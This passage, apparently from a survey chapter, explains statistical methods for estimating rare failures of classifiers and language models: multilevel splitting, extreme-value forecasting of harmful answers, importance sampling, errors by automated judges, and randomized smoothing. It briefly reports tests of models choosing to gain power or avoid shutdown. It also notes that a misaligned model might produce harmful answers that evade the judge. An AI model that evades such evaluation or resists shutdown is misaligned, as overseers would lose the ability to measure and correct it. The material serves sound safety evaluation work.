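These were simulated tasks with agents the researchers had trained themselves. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of two learned search methods, Adaptive Stress Testing and Diffusion-based Failure Sampling, on a commercial self-driving truck system. Both found failures where random testing found none. The paper then looks for common patterns in the sensor noise that led to the failures, which could help engineers diagnose the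 cause. This is good evidence that guided search can find failures in a commercial product, but much weaker evidence about how often the truck would fail on the road, because that depends on whether the search found all the common kinds of failure and on how realistic the simulated noise was.

### Multilevel splitting

Uesato and colleagues needed weaker agents because their failure signal was binary. It recorded whether a humanoid fell, but not how close it came to falling. A classifier's scores do show how close it came to a mistake, and *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses those scores to break one rare event into a sequence of more common ones. This technique, called multilevel splitting, dates from 1951.

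Let $s(x)$ be the margin with its sign reversed (the best wrong score minus the right one), so the classifier fails when $s(x)\ge0$. Choose levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K=0$. An input that reaches one level must also have reached all the lower ones, so

$$p=\Pr[s\ge L_1]\times\Pr[s\ge L_2\mid s\ge L_1]\times\cdots\times\Pr[s\ge 0\mid s\ge L_{K-1}].$$

With enough levels, each factor is large enough to estimate from a moderate number of samples. In their first experiment, Webb and colleagues proceeded as follows:

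1. Draw 10,000 inputs from $D$ and calculate $s$ for each.
2. Set the next level so that a tenth of the inputs reach it.
3. Discard the others and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy through 1,000 small random steps, refusing any step that would take it below the level or outside the permitted inputs. This spreads the copies over the part of the input space that reaches the level.
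5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the shares.

If six levels each keep a tenth of the inputs and 30% of the last set are failures, the estimate is $0.1^6\times0.3=3\times10^{-7}$. If the classifier can't fail, the levels never reach 0, so the procedure stops when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and returns a probability of zero.

Splitting needs fewer runs of the network than random testing only when failures are very rare. With these settings, each level takes 10 million runs. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes five levels, or 50 million runs, while random testing needs only 10 million for a 10% error. Estimating a rate of $10^{-15}$ takes 150 million runs, while random testing would need $10^{17}$. If the copies were independent, the relative error from splitting would be about 7% for the 1 in 100,000 rate and 12% for the $10^{-15}$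 rate.

Webb and colleagues compared splitting with formal verification, which proves mathematically whether any permitted input can break a rule. They used a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide, and 500 rules that others had already checked. The network could break 172 of them. Splitting classified all 500 correctly and typically took about 3 seconds per rule. Random testing used 10 billion samples and about 3 minutes per rule, but found no violation for 8 of the 172. When splitting finds a violation, the input proves that the network can break the rule, and anyone can check it. A reported zero means only that the search found nothing above the minimum probability.

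The method also worked on larger networks, including one with about 2 million parameters, and its estimates agreed with those from random testing wherever random testing could produce one. Webb and colleagues also tracked a digit classifier as they trained it to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Failures from changes of up to 0.2 became rarer too, but failures from changes of up to 0.3 became more common after about 20 rounds of training. A test that checks only whether a failure exists would not have shown either trend unless the failures had disappeared altogether.

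Splitting doesn't need a proposal, but it can still miss failures without warning. If the inputs around one group of failures have scores that look safe until very close to the failures, step 3 discards those inputs early, and the copies gather around other failures. The random moves in step 4 would then have to carry some copies back, which becomes harder as the level rises. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting can therefore underestimate a probability, as importance sampling can.

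*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that splitting works better than some alternatives when inputs have many dimensions, and that researchers have used it to test driving software. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use splitting in a hypothesis test for large networks. The test declares a network locally robust if the estimated probability of failure is below a critical level, which someone must choose. Its guarantees hold for a finite number of samples.

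### When the inputs are not random

However low a failure rate a test requires, a network that passes can still be easy to attack. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with an artificial task in which every input has a clear right answer. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the network has to identify which sphere the point is on.

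"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The network made no errors on 20 million test points, which puts the 95% upper limit on its error rate at about 1 in 7 million. Projected gradient descent from random points still found errors. The attack pulled each point back onto its own sphere after every step so that the correct label couldn't change. On the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was on average 0.18 from a random point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

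A simpler network shows where such errors come from. It rotates the input, calculates $\sum_i\alpha_i z_i^2$, where the $z_i$ are the 500 rotated coordinates, and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the sum exceeds 1. It makes no errors if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, yet the network again made no errors in 20 million random tests. A random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so coefficients that are too high and too low mostly cancel out. Gilmer and colleagues estimate the error rate at about $10^{-20}$, although the caption of one of their graphs gives $10^{-11}$, with 394 coefficients outside the range.

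At an error rate of $10^{-20}$ and a billion random tests a second, a tester would wait about 3,000 years on average for the first error. An attacker who can read the coefficients doesn't have to search. If one coefficient is 1.2, the point with a 1 in the corresponding coordinate and zeros elsewhere lies on the inner sphere, but the network classifies it as being on the outer one.

Reducing the error rate pushes errors further away, but very slowly. Gilmer and colleagues prove that, for any model of the two spheres, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-e)/\sqrt{500}$, where $e$ is the error rate on that sphere and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This limit is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.23 at 1 in 10 million, so making errors 100,000 times rarer slightly more than doubles it. *Are adversarial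 examples inevitable?* (2018) uses similar geometry to show that in high dimensions, almost every point on a sphere is close to any set that isn't too small. Real images don't fill a sphere evenly, so these distances don't apply to photographs.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unsuitable against an effective adversary. Failures can exist even if their total probability is below the chosen minimum, or exactly zero.

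An estimate of $p$ therefore depends on the assumption that the attacker's inputs will come from $D$. The humanoid example shows how much this assumption matters. With the predictor, it took 33 episodes to find a fall, and the importance weights convert that high failure rate back to the ordinary rate of 1 in 110,000. An attacker who can choose the starting pose has no reason to apply the weights. Uesato and colleagues point out that the fastest way to cause a failure is to try the single most dangerous start repeatedly, which ignores $D$ except for the limits it places on possible starts.

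One response is to include attackers in the distribution. Suppose a share $a$ of the humanoid's episodes begins from poses chosen by someone with the predictor, who succeeds once in 33 attempts. These episodes cause more falls than all the others together if

$$\frac{a}{33}>\frac{1-a}{110{,}000},$$

which is true when $a$ exceeds about 0.03%, or one episode in 3,300. Measuring the ordinary failure rate more precisely would then improve the total very little. The result would depend mainly on $a$ and on the attacker's skill, for which random testing provides no data.

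Another approach is to draw the starting point at random and let the attacker choose the worst change to it, as in local adversarial risk. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) shows how to bound this risk from above and below for a type of model that predicts a number by fitting a band around a line. The method surrounds each data point with a region of possible attacks and counts the model as failing if any part of the region falls outside the band. The bounds use only the training data, need almost no assumptions about the distribution, and remain valid for stronger attacks than the model was trained to resist.

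This is stronger than an estimate based on random changes, because it allows for the worst point in each region. But the data must be independent draws from one distribution, and the tester must state the region in advance. The method covers support vector models and others trained by similar optimisation, but not ordinary neural networks. It also wouldn't cover an attacker in the bird-or-bicycle contest, who doesn't have to start from a random photograph or stay near one.

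If an attacker may submit any picture that people can recognise, a tester would need a distribution over all such pictures to estimate the failure rate. A generative model could supply one, but the attacker could look for pictures that the generator almost never produces. Even a good distribution would describe the attacker's behaviour only until the first success, because an attacker who finds one picture that the model gets wrong, and can resubmit it, can make the model fail every time from then on.

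## Forecasting rare failures of language models

A language model usually draws its reply at random, so the same query may get a harmless answer a thousand times and then a harmful one. Tests can easily miss such failures because they typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send deployed models billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a small test what will happen at the larger scale, even when the test produced no failures.

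### Three measures of risk

Their method starts from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. If $J(x,z)$ is 1 when the answer $z$ to the query $x$ shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, the elicitation probability is

$$\rho(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim m_\theta(x)}\,[J(x,z)].$$

A single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, while a query's elicitation probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Two queries that both got a harmless answer in a test may have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion. Detecting that difference requires repeated sampling or a calculation from the model's output probabilities.

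Suppose a deployed model receives $n$ queries, all from the same distribution $D$. Jones and colleagues measure the risk in three ways:

- The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ queries, $\max_i \rho(x_i)$.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau$, or $\Pr_{x\sim D}[\rho(x)>\tau]$.
- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once, $1-\prod_i(1-\rho(x_i))$.

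If a model has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million on each of a million queries, its worst-query risk is also 1 in a million, and its behaviour frequency is zero for any threshold above that level. Its aggregate risk is still 63%. If a second model has an elicitation probability of 90% on one query and never fails on the others, its worst-query risk and aggregate risk are both 90%. A developer could fix the second model by blocking that query, but blocking one query would barely reduce the first model's aggregate risk.

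The worst-query risk is still not a worst case over all possible prompts, because it covers only the queries that happen to arrive.

### Extrapolating to the worst query

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each test query and convert it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log\rho)$. The score rises with $\rho$ and has no upper limit.
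2. Assume that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, one of only three types that the maximum of many independent draws can approach under fairly general conditions. The share of queries above a high score $\psi$ then falls exponentially, as $e^{a\psi+b}$ with $a<0$.
3. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches, and $\psi_n$ the corresponding score. Setting $e^{a\psi_n+b}=1/n$ gives $\psi_n=-(\log n+b)/a$. (The paper prints a minus sign before $b$, which must be a mistake.)
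4. Convert the score back into a probability:

$$-\log Q(n)=e^{-\psi_n}=C\,n^{-k},\qquad k=-\frac1a,\quad C=e^{b/a}.$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks $-\log Q$ by a constant factor. Jones and colleagues estimate $a$ and $b$ by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, and use $Q(n)$ as the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries.

Suppose that the top 1% of test queries start at an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% at 1 in 10,000. The negative base-10 logarithm of the probability then falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third each time the share of queries shrinks tenfold, the forecasts are as follows.

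| Number of queries | $-\log_{10}Q$ | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.35 | 45% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few queries at the top. In a test of 1,000 queries, where the top 0.1% starts depends on roughly one query. If it started at 1 in 20,000 instead, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.6%.

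The case for the Gumbel type rests partly on an analogy with training. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the average $-\log$ probability it assigns to real text falls along a similar curve. Picking the best of more and more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow the same pattern. The analogy is a reason to try the formula, but tests are needed to show that it works.

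### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests measured whether models would give information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the results on much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to $-\log\rho$ for all the test queries instead of only the highest-scoring ones.

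To save computation, most tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, or of an informative keyword within it, instead of judging whether an answer was harmful. This probability can be calculated directly from the model's output probabilities. The errors below are average differences in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
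|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or about 3,000-fold. The method is therefore fairly accurate most of the time and occasionally very wrong. Larger tests reduced the average error from about 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

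Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal method 72% of the time. Even a perfect value of $Q(n)$ would be too low 63% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of $n$ queries exceeds a level that one query in $n$ reaches on average. The extreme-value method's lower rate therefore suggests that its fitted lines tend to rise too steeply, overestimating the risk, which is the safer error.

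A smaller test, closer to real misuse, sampled at least 100 Claude 3.5 Haiku answers to each query and counted those that contained the keyword. The forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by 17 percentage points on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed one half.

The last row of the table comes from a test without attackers. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to gain power or avoid being switched off. They acknowledge that these choices may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

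The simulated attackers in the misuse tests did not adapt. Every query about a given substance came from the same generator with the same instructions, and the generator never saw the model's answers. A person who gets a refusal tries something else, so their tenth query doesn't come from the same distribution as their first. The forecasts describe how risk grows as more people make the same kind of attempt, but not how it grows as one person learns what works. Expert testing and bounties are better ways to measure that.

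### Estimating the risk of one query

A forecast's accuracy depends on the elicitation probabilities it starts from, and measuring these by plain sampling takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first used brute force to measure how much a single answer misses. They gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests, and an automated judge scored the answers. The table compares one answer per request, built from the model's most likely token at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request.

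| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request with an elicitation probability of only 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted in the second column, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is not the rate at which it gave harmful answers. But the table shows that a refusal in a single test is weak evidence of what happens after many attempts. It also separates two models that looked equally safe at 1.6%.

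Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 answers each time. They draw answers to a fixed query from a modified copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The copy's probabilities can be mixed with the original's at each token (a word or part of one), so that the copy can produce any answer the original can. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but if the original contributes 10% of the mixture, the weight of a 100-token answer could in principle be as high as $10^{100}$.

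The estimates generally agreed with brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no failure 95% of the time. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, and it reduced the number of samples most when these were rare.

The comparison with brute-force sampling can't confirm much smaller estimates. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the sampling produces only one failure on average, and Angell and colleagues excluded queries for which it produced none. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to check by sampling. The method also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model.

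The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Another language model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past any safeguards. The rewordings generally kept the meaning but often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's probability rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. The first number is an unverified estimate, but a few dozen samples would be enough to check the second. A low elicitation probability for one phrasing is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request phrased differently.

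Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst-query risk on the other 70%. This was easier than predicting the risk of new requests would be. If they split the rewordings at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request had some in both parts, since the chance that all 25 rewordings of a request land in the larger part is $0.7^{25}$, or about 1 in 7,500.

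### Estimates without an example

A failure can also be rare because few inputs cause it, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied this case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Their task is to estimate how often a small language model outputs one particular token when given random strings of tokens from a stated distribution. The model always outputs the most likely next token. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reuse this task for target tokens with output probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

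Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method for estimating the probability that a language model produces a particular rare token. The first searches for inputs that produce the token and applies importance weights to them. The second runs the model on ordinary inputs, records its internal activations just before the output, and extrapolates to activations that would produce the token. One version of the second method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 recorded activations yield a million artificial ones. Recombining them is valid only if the two parts are independent, which the method doesn't ensure.

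Search and extrapolation both beat random sampling, and search did better than extrapolation. Wu and Hilton still want better methods that don't depend on finding an example of a failure. Adversarial training can correct only failures that somebody has found, whereas a developer who could estimate the probability of a failure could train the model to lower that estimate. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular 40-digit number. A search would almost certainly miss the number and return an estimate of zero. A method based on how the model processes its inputs might in principle reveal that such a number exists.

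### How to score an estimate

The ranking of these methods depends on how one scores their errors. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability $q$ and an estimate $p$ is

$$\frac qp-\log\frac qp-1.$$

This score depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so a tenfold error counts the same at 1 in a billion as at 1 in 100,000. But the score is infinite when the estimate is zero, which is common with search methods. Wu and Hilton therefore used a formula fitted to the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them. The adjustment could turn a zero into a small positive number, which presumably helped the search methods. Nobody could make the same adjustment in a real application, where the true probabilities are unknown.

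Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite:

$$B(q\,|\,p)=\int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ limits the penalty for an estimate of zero, and $\alpha$ sets the relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates. At $\alpha=1.5$, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor give about the same loss. At $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0$, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss, which is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. For every such choice of $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, reporting the true probability gives the lowest loss.

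They also introduce an estimator that applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal activations, moving in stages towards activations that would produce the target token. When the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were roughly equal, it beat the older extrapolation method on one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on a two-layer model. When the penalties fell mainly on underestimates, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer auditing for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it for that reason, although an estimator that always gave a high probability would avoid underestimates even more reliably.

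Their estimator draws activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones, and some of the extreme activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text. The reference values are also uncertain because they come from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which a token with a probability of 1 in a billion appeared only about four times. Both methods remain untested on models with more than four layers.

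### Checking estimates at one in a billion

Better reference values are possible if the event is simple enough. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026) mainly estimates the chance that a given token $v$ appears anywhere in a random answer of up to 50 tokens. This equals the average, over ordinary answers, of

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Pr(v\mid y_{<\ell})\;\mathbf 1[v\text{ has not yet appeared}],$$

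where $L$ is the length of the answer and $y_{<\ell}$ is the text before position $\ell$. The model calculates a probability for every token at every step, so each answer contributes to the average even if $v$ never appears in it. The resulting reference values had standard errors of around 1% for events as rare as 1 in a billion.

The estimator itself doesn't use this shortcut, which wouldn't work for most failures. It trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often and then applies importance weights to the copy's answers. If the copy produces the event with probability $r$, the relative variance of an estimate from $N$ answers is

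$$\frac1N\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

The first term is large if the event remains rare. In the second, $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the copy has raised the probabilities of the different ways the event can happen. Small differences multiply over a long answer, so if the copy makes each of 50 tokens 10% less likely than the original does, the answer's weight is about 190.

Training therefore rewards the copy for making the event more likely and penalises it for moving away from the original model, with the penalty adjusted according to how uneven the observed weights are. The reward doesn't have to match the event exactly. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the reward could depend on the deletion command alone. Rewarding some harmless deletions wastes samples, but failing to reward one of the ways the failure can happen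 may leave it out of the estimate. As with any proposal, the sample may be missing some kinds of failure even when the weights are similar.

After training, the method used 128 answers per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Across these rare events, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the training of the copy. The method could still be much more accurate. If the copy produced the event half of the time and amplified every route to it equally, an estimate from 128 answers would have a standard error of only 9%.

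### Models that outsiders can only query

These estimators need access to a model's weights, internal activations or output probabilities. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. It generates each prompt by drawing a random point in 200 dimensions and converting it into a string of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a second, usually small, model. It then applies multilevel splitting, keeping the 100 of each 1,000 prompts that produced the most extreme answers.

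They measured two failures that waste computing power: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. With the same prompt distribution, the estimated chance of an overlong answer ranged from 0.4% for Qwen3-14B to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The method also worked on two commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, had an estimated chance of about 1 in 3,000 of exceeding 20,000 tokens. The estimate took 3,700 queries, and random testing with the same number would have produced about one such answer.

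Eshra and colleagues repeated the estimate five times in each of four cases and compared the results with random sampling. Each average fell within the 95% interval from random sampling. The researchers do not claim that their estimates are accurate for much rarer events.

Changing the prompt distribution often mattered as much as changing the model. For one Nemotron model, the estimated chance of an overlong answer was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts built from another model's. Both estimates may be correct, since they are for different prompt distributions. Eshra and colleagues note that their figures don't estimate how often the failure would occur with real users, who rarely send random strings of tokens.

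### Errors by automated judges

Deciding whether an answer is harmful requires judgement, unlike counting tokens. People can't read millions of answers, so researchers rely on automated judges, whose mistakes can badly distort the estimate when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The measured rate is then about 100 times the true one. A judge that missed half of the harmful answers but flagged no harmless ones would only halve the estimate.

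False alarms could also inflate the results after 10,000 samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 7,400 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 74% of requests even if the model never gave any. False alarms probably don't explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, because the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms were equally common for both models, they would account for at most about 18 of the 74 points. But they may not be, because models refuse in different styles and the judge may misclassify some refusals more often than others.

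Drawing more samples doesn't correct the judge's errors, because the estimate approaches the probability that the judge flags an answer rather than the probability that the answer is harmful. Importance sampling makes false alarms easier to correct because it produces many flagged answers. People could check some of them and reduce the estimate by the weighted share that turn out to be harmless. Finding the failures that a judge misses is harder, since people would have to read unflagged answers, nearly all of which are harmless. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might produce harmful answers that evade the judge.

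The simpler measures that Jones and colleagues use also make errors. Searching for a fixed sentence misses outputs that give the same information in other words, and a keyword can appear in a warning as well as in an instruction. The most accurately verified estimates are for single tokens, which can be detected without judgement, but a token's appearance is a poor proxy for harm. For events that a judge defines, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* notes that accurate reference values at very low probabilities would take a prohibitive amount of computing power.

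### When the tail changes

A forecast also fails if the rarest queries don't follow the pattern seen in the test. Suppose one query in a million uses an approach that works 90% of the time, while all the others follow the pattern in the earlier example. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of including such a query, so the forecast for a million queries would almost certainly still be 6.5%. But a million queries have a 63% chance of including at least one, which would make the worst-query risk at least 90%.

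The formula can also be too pessimistic. As $n$ grows, $C\,n^{-k}$ approaches zero and the forecast approaches 100% for any model, so the formula can't represent a safeguard that keeps every query's elicitation probability below, say, 5%. In the example, the forecast would pass 5% between 100,000 and a million queries.

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three powers of ten and suggest that forecasting for real deployments would require only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 test queries to a billion covers six powers of ten, twice the longest range they tested, and a pattern that holds over the first three may not continue.

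Their tests also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same distribution. If the most dangerous queries become $c$ times as common in real use, then $n$ real queries carry the same worst-query risk as $cn$ queries from the test distribution. In the example, if someone publishes a method that makes the most dangerous queries 1,000 times as common, the forecast for 100,000 queries rises from 1.7% to 30%. An attacker who adapts to the model's answers deliberately causes the same kind of shift, and may also find queries that the test distribution would never produce.

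Jones and colleagues suggest handling ordinary changes in use by continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. This would reveal a gradual rise in the highest probabilities before a failure becomes likely, but it would give little warning of an attacker whose first successful query is unlike any earlier query.

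## What can be proved about the worst case

Testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. A certificate is a proof about every input in a set, including those nobody tested. Producing one requires a formal description of the set, a property to check (for example, that the model always answers "bird"), and a procedure that covers the whole set without running the model on each input.

Sometimes the procedure is short. Gilmer and colleagues trained a quadratic network on two concentric spheres. Checking whether its 500 coefficients all fall in a permitted range shows whether it makes any errors, which random tests could not settle. When they trained it on 50 million points instead of a million, every coefficient fell in that range, so that network provably makes no errors. The proof is easy because two equations define the inputs and their labels, and the network is a short formula.

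### Bounding a tiny network

Ordinary neural networks take more work. Consider one with two inputs and two hidden units, each of which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad s=h_1-h_2-0.5.$$

The network answers "bird" if $s$ is positive and "bicycle" otherwise. For the input $(0.6,\,0.4)$, the score is $1.0-0.2-0.5=0.3$, so the answer is "bird". Suppose this is correct, and that an attacker may change each input by up to 0.1 without changing the correct answer. Interval arithmetic works out the range of every quantity in turn:

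1. $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. $h_1$ therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.4.
3. The score is at least $0.8-0.4-0.5=-0.1$.

This lower limit is negative, so the method can't certify the input, even though no attack exists. Step 3 combines the lowest $h_1$, which requires $x_1=0.5$, with the highest $h_2$, which requires $x_1=0.7$, and no single input has both. An exact method accounts for this. Since $x_1-x_2$ never falls below zero here, the score simplifies to $2x_2-0.5$, which is at least 0.1. The network withstands any change of less than 0.15 per input, but interval arithmetic can certify only changes below 0.075.

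*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which always determine whether an attack exists, from conservative ones, which either prove that none exists or are inconclusive. Exact methods require a lot of computation because each hidden unit can be on or off, so the number of combinations doubles with each unit. The network is linear and easy to check for any one combination, but 100,000 units have $2^{100{,}000}$ combinations. Solvers rule out most of these without examining them, but as of 2019 exact methods had only handled networks of up to about 100,000 units, and those networks needed special training that limited what they could learn. Conservative methods could handle larger networks, but none large enough to classify ImageNet photographs.

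### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid analysing the network at all. They take any classifier $f$, run it on many noisy copies of an image, and return the class that it chooses most often. The noise is Gaussian, which means that every pixel value changes by an independent normal random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose $f$ chooses the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and any other class with probability at most $p_B$. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within an $\ell_2$ distance of

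$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the radius is $0.25\times(2.326+2.326)\approx1.16$, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

The proof is simplest with two classes. An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Nothing is known about $f$ except $p_A$, so the proof looks for the function that would lose the most votes from this move. That function turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and its share of votes for the top class falls to

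$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In the example, a change of 1.0 can reduce the share from 99% to as little as 63%, and a change of 1.16 can reduce it to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the result is tight, meaning that no region larger than the ball can be certified if the two probabilities are all that anyone knows about $f$.

The probabilities are estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. In ordinary use the classifier needs far fewer copies, but it abstains if the vote is close. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can bring the vote near 50%, so that the classifier often abstains, though it will rarely give a wrong label.

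The table shows their results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test photographs that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at that radius.

| $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These figures date from 2019 and don't show the best results of 2025 and 2026. Better classifiers can raise the percentages, but increasing the radii is harder. Even if the classifier labels all 100,000 noisy copies correctly, the largest radius certifiable with 99.9% confidence is about $3.8\sigma$. Reaching $5\sigma$ would require about 24 million copies.

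### One pixel to the left

A radius of 1 is enough to change a single pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 levels out of 255, but not to shift the picture slightly. If the left half of a 224 by 224 pixel image is black and the right half is white, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes one column of 224 pixels in three colour channels. The $\ell_2$ distance is then $\sqrt{672}\approx25.9$, which is 22 times the radius of 1.16 in the example. The shifted copy would stay within that radius only if the two halves differed by no more than about 11 levels out of 255. Most photographs contain many edges stronger than that.

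Certifying a larger ball wouldn't solve the problem. With 100,000 copies, certifying a radius of 25.9 would require noise with a standard deviation of 6.8, nearly seven times the whole range from black to white, which would hide most of the detail in a photograph. The ball would also contain pictures of other things. A change of 19 turned Tramèr and colleagues' picture of a goldfinch into one of a pineapple, so a classifier certified on a ball that includes the shifted copy could have to call a pineapple a goldfinch.

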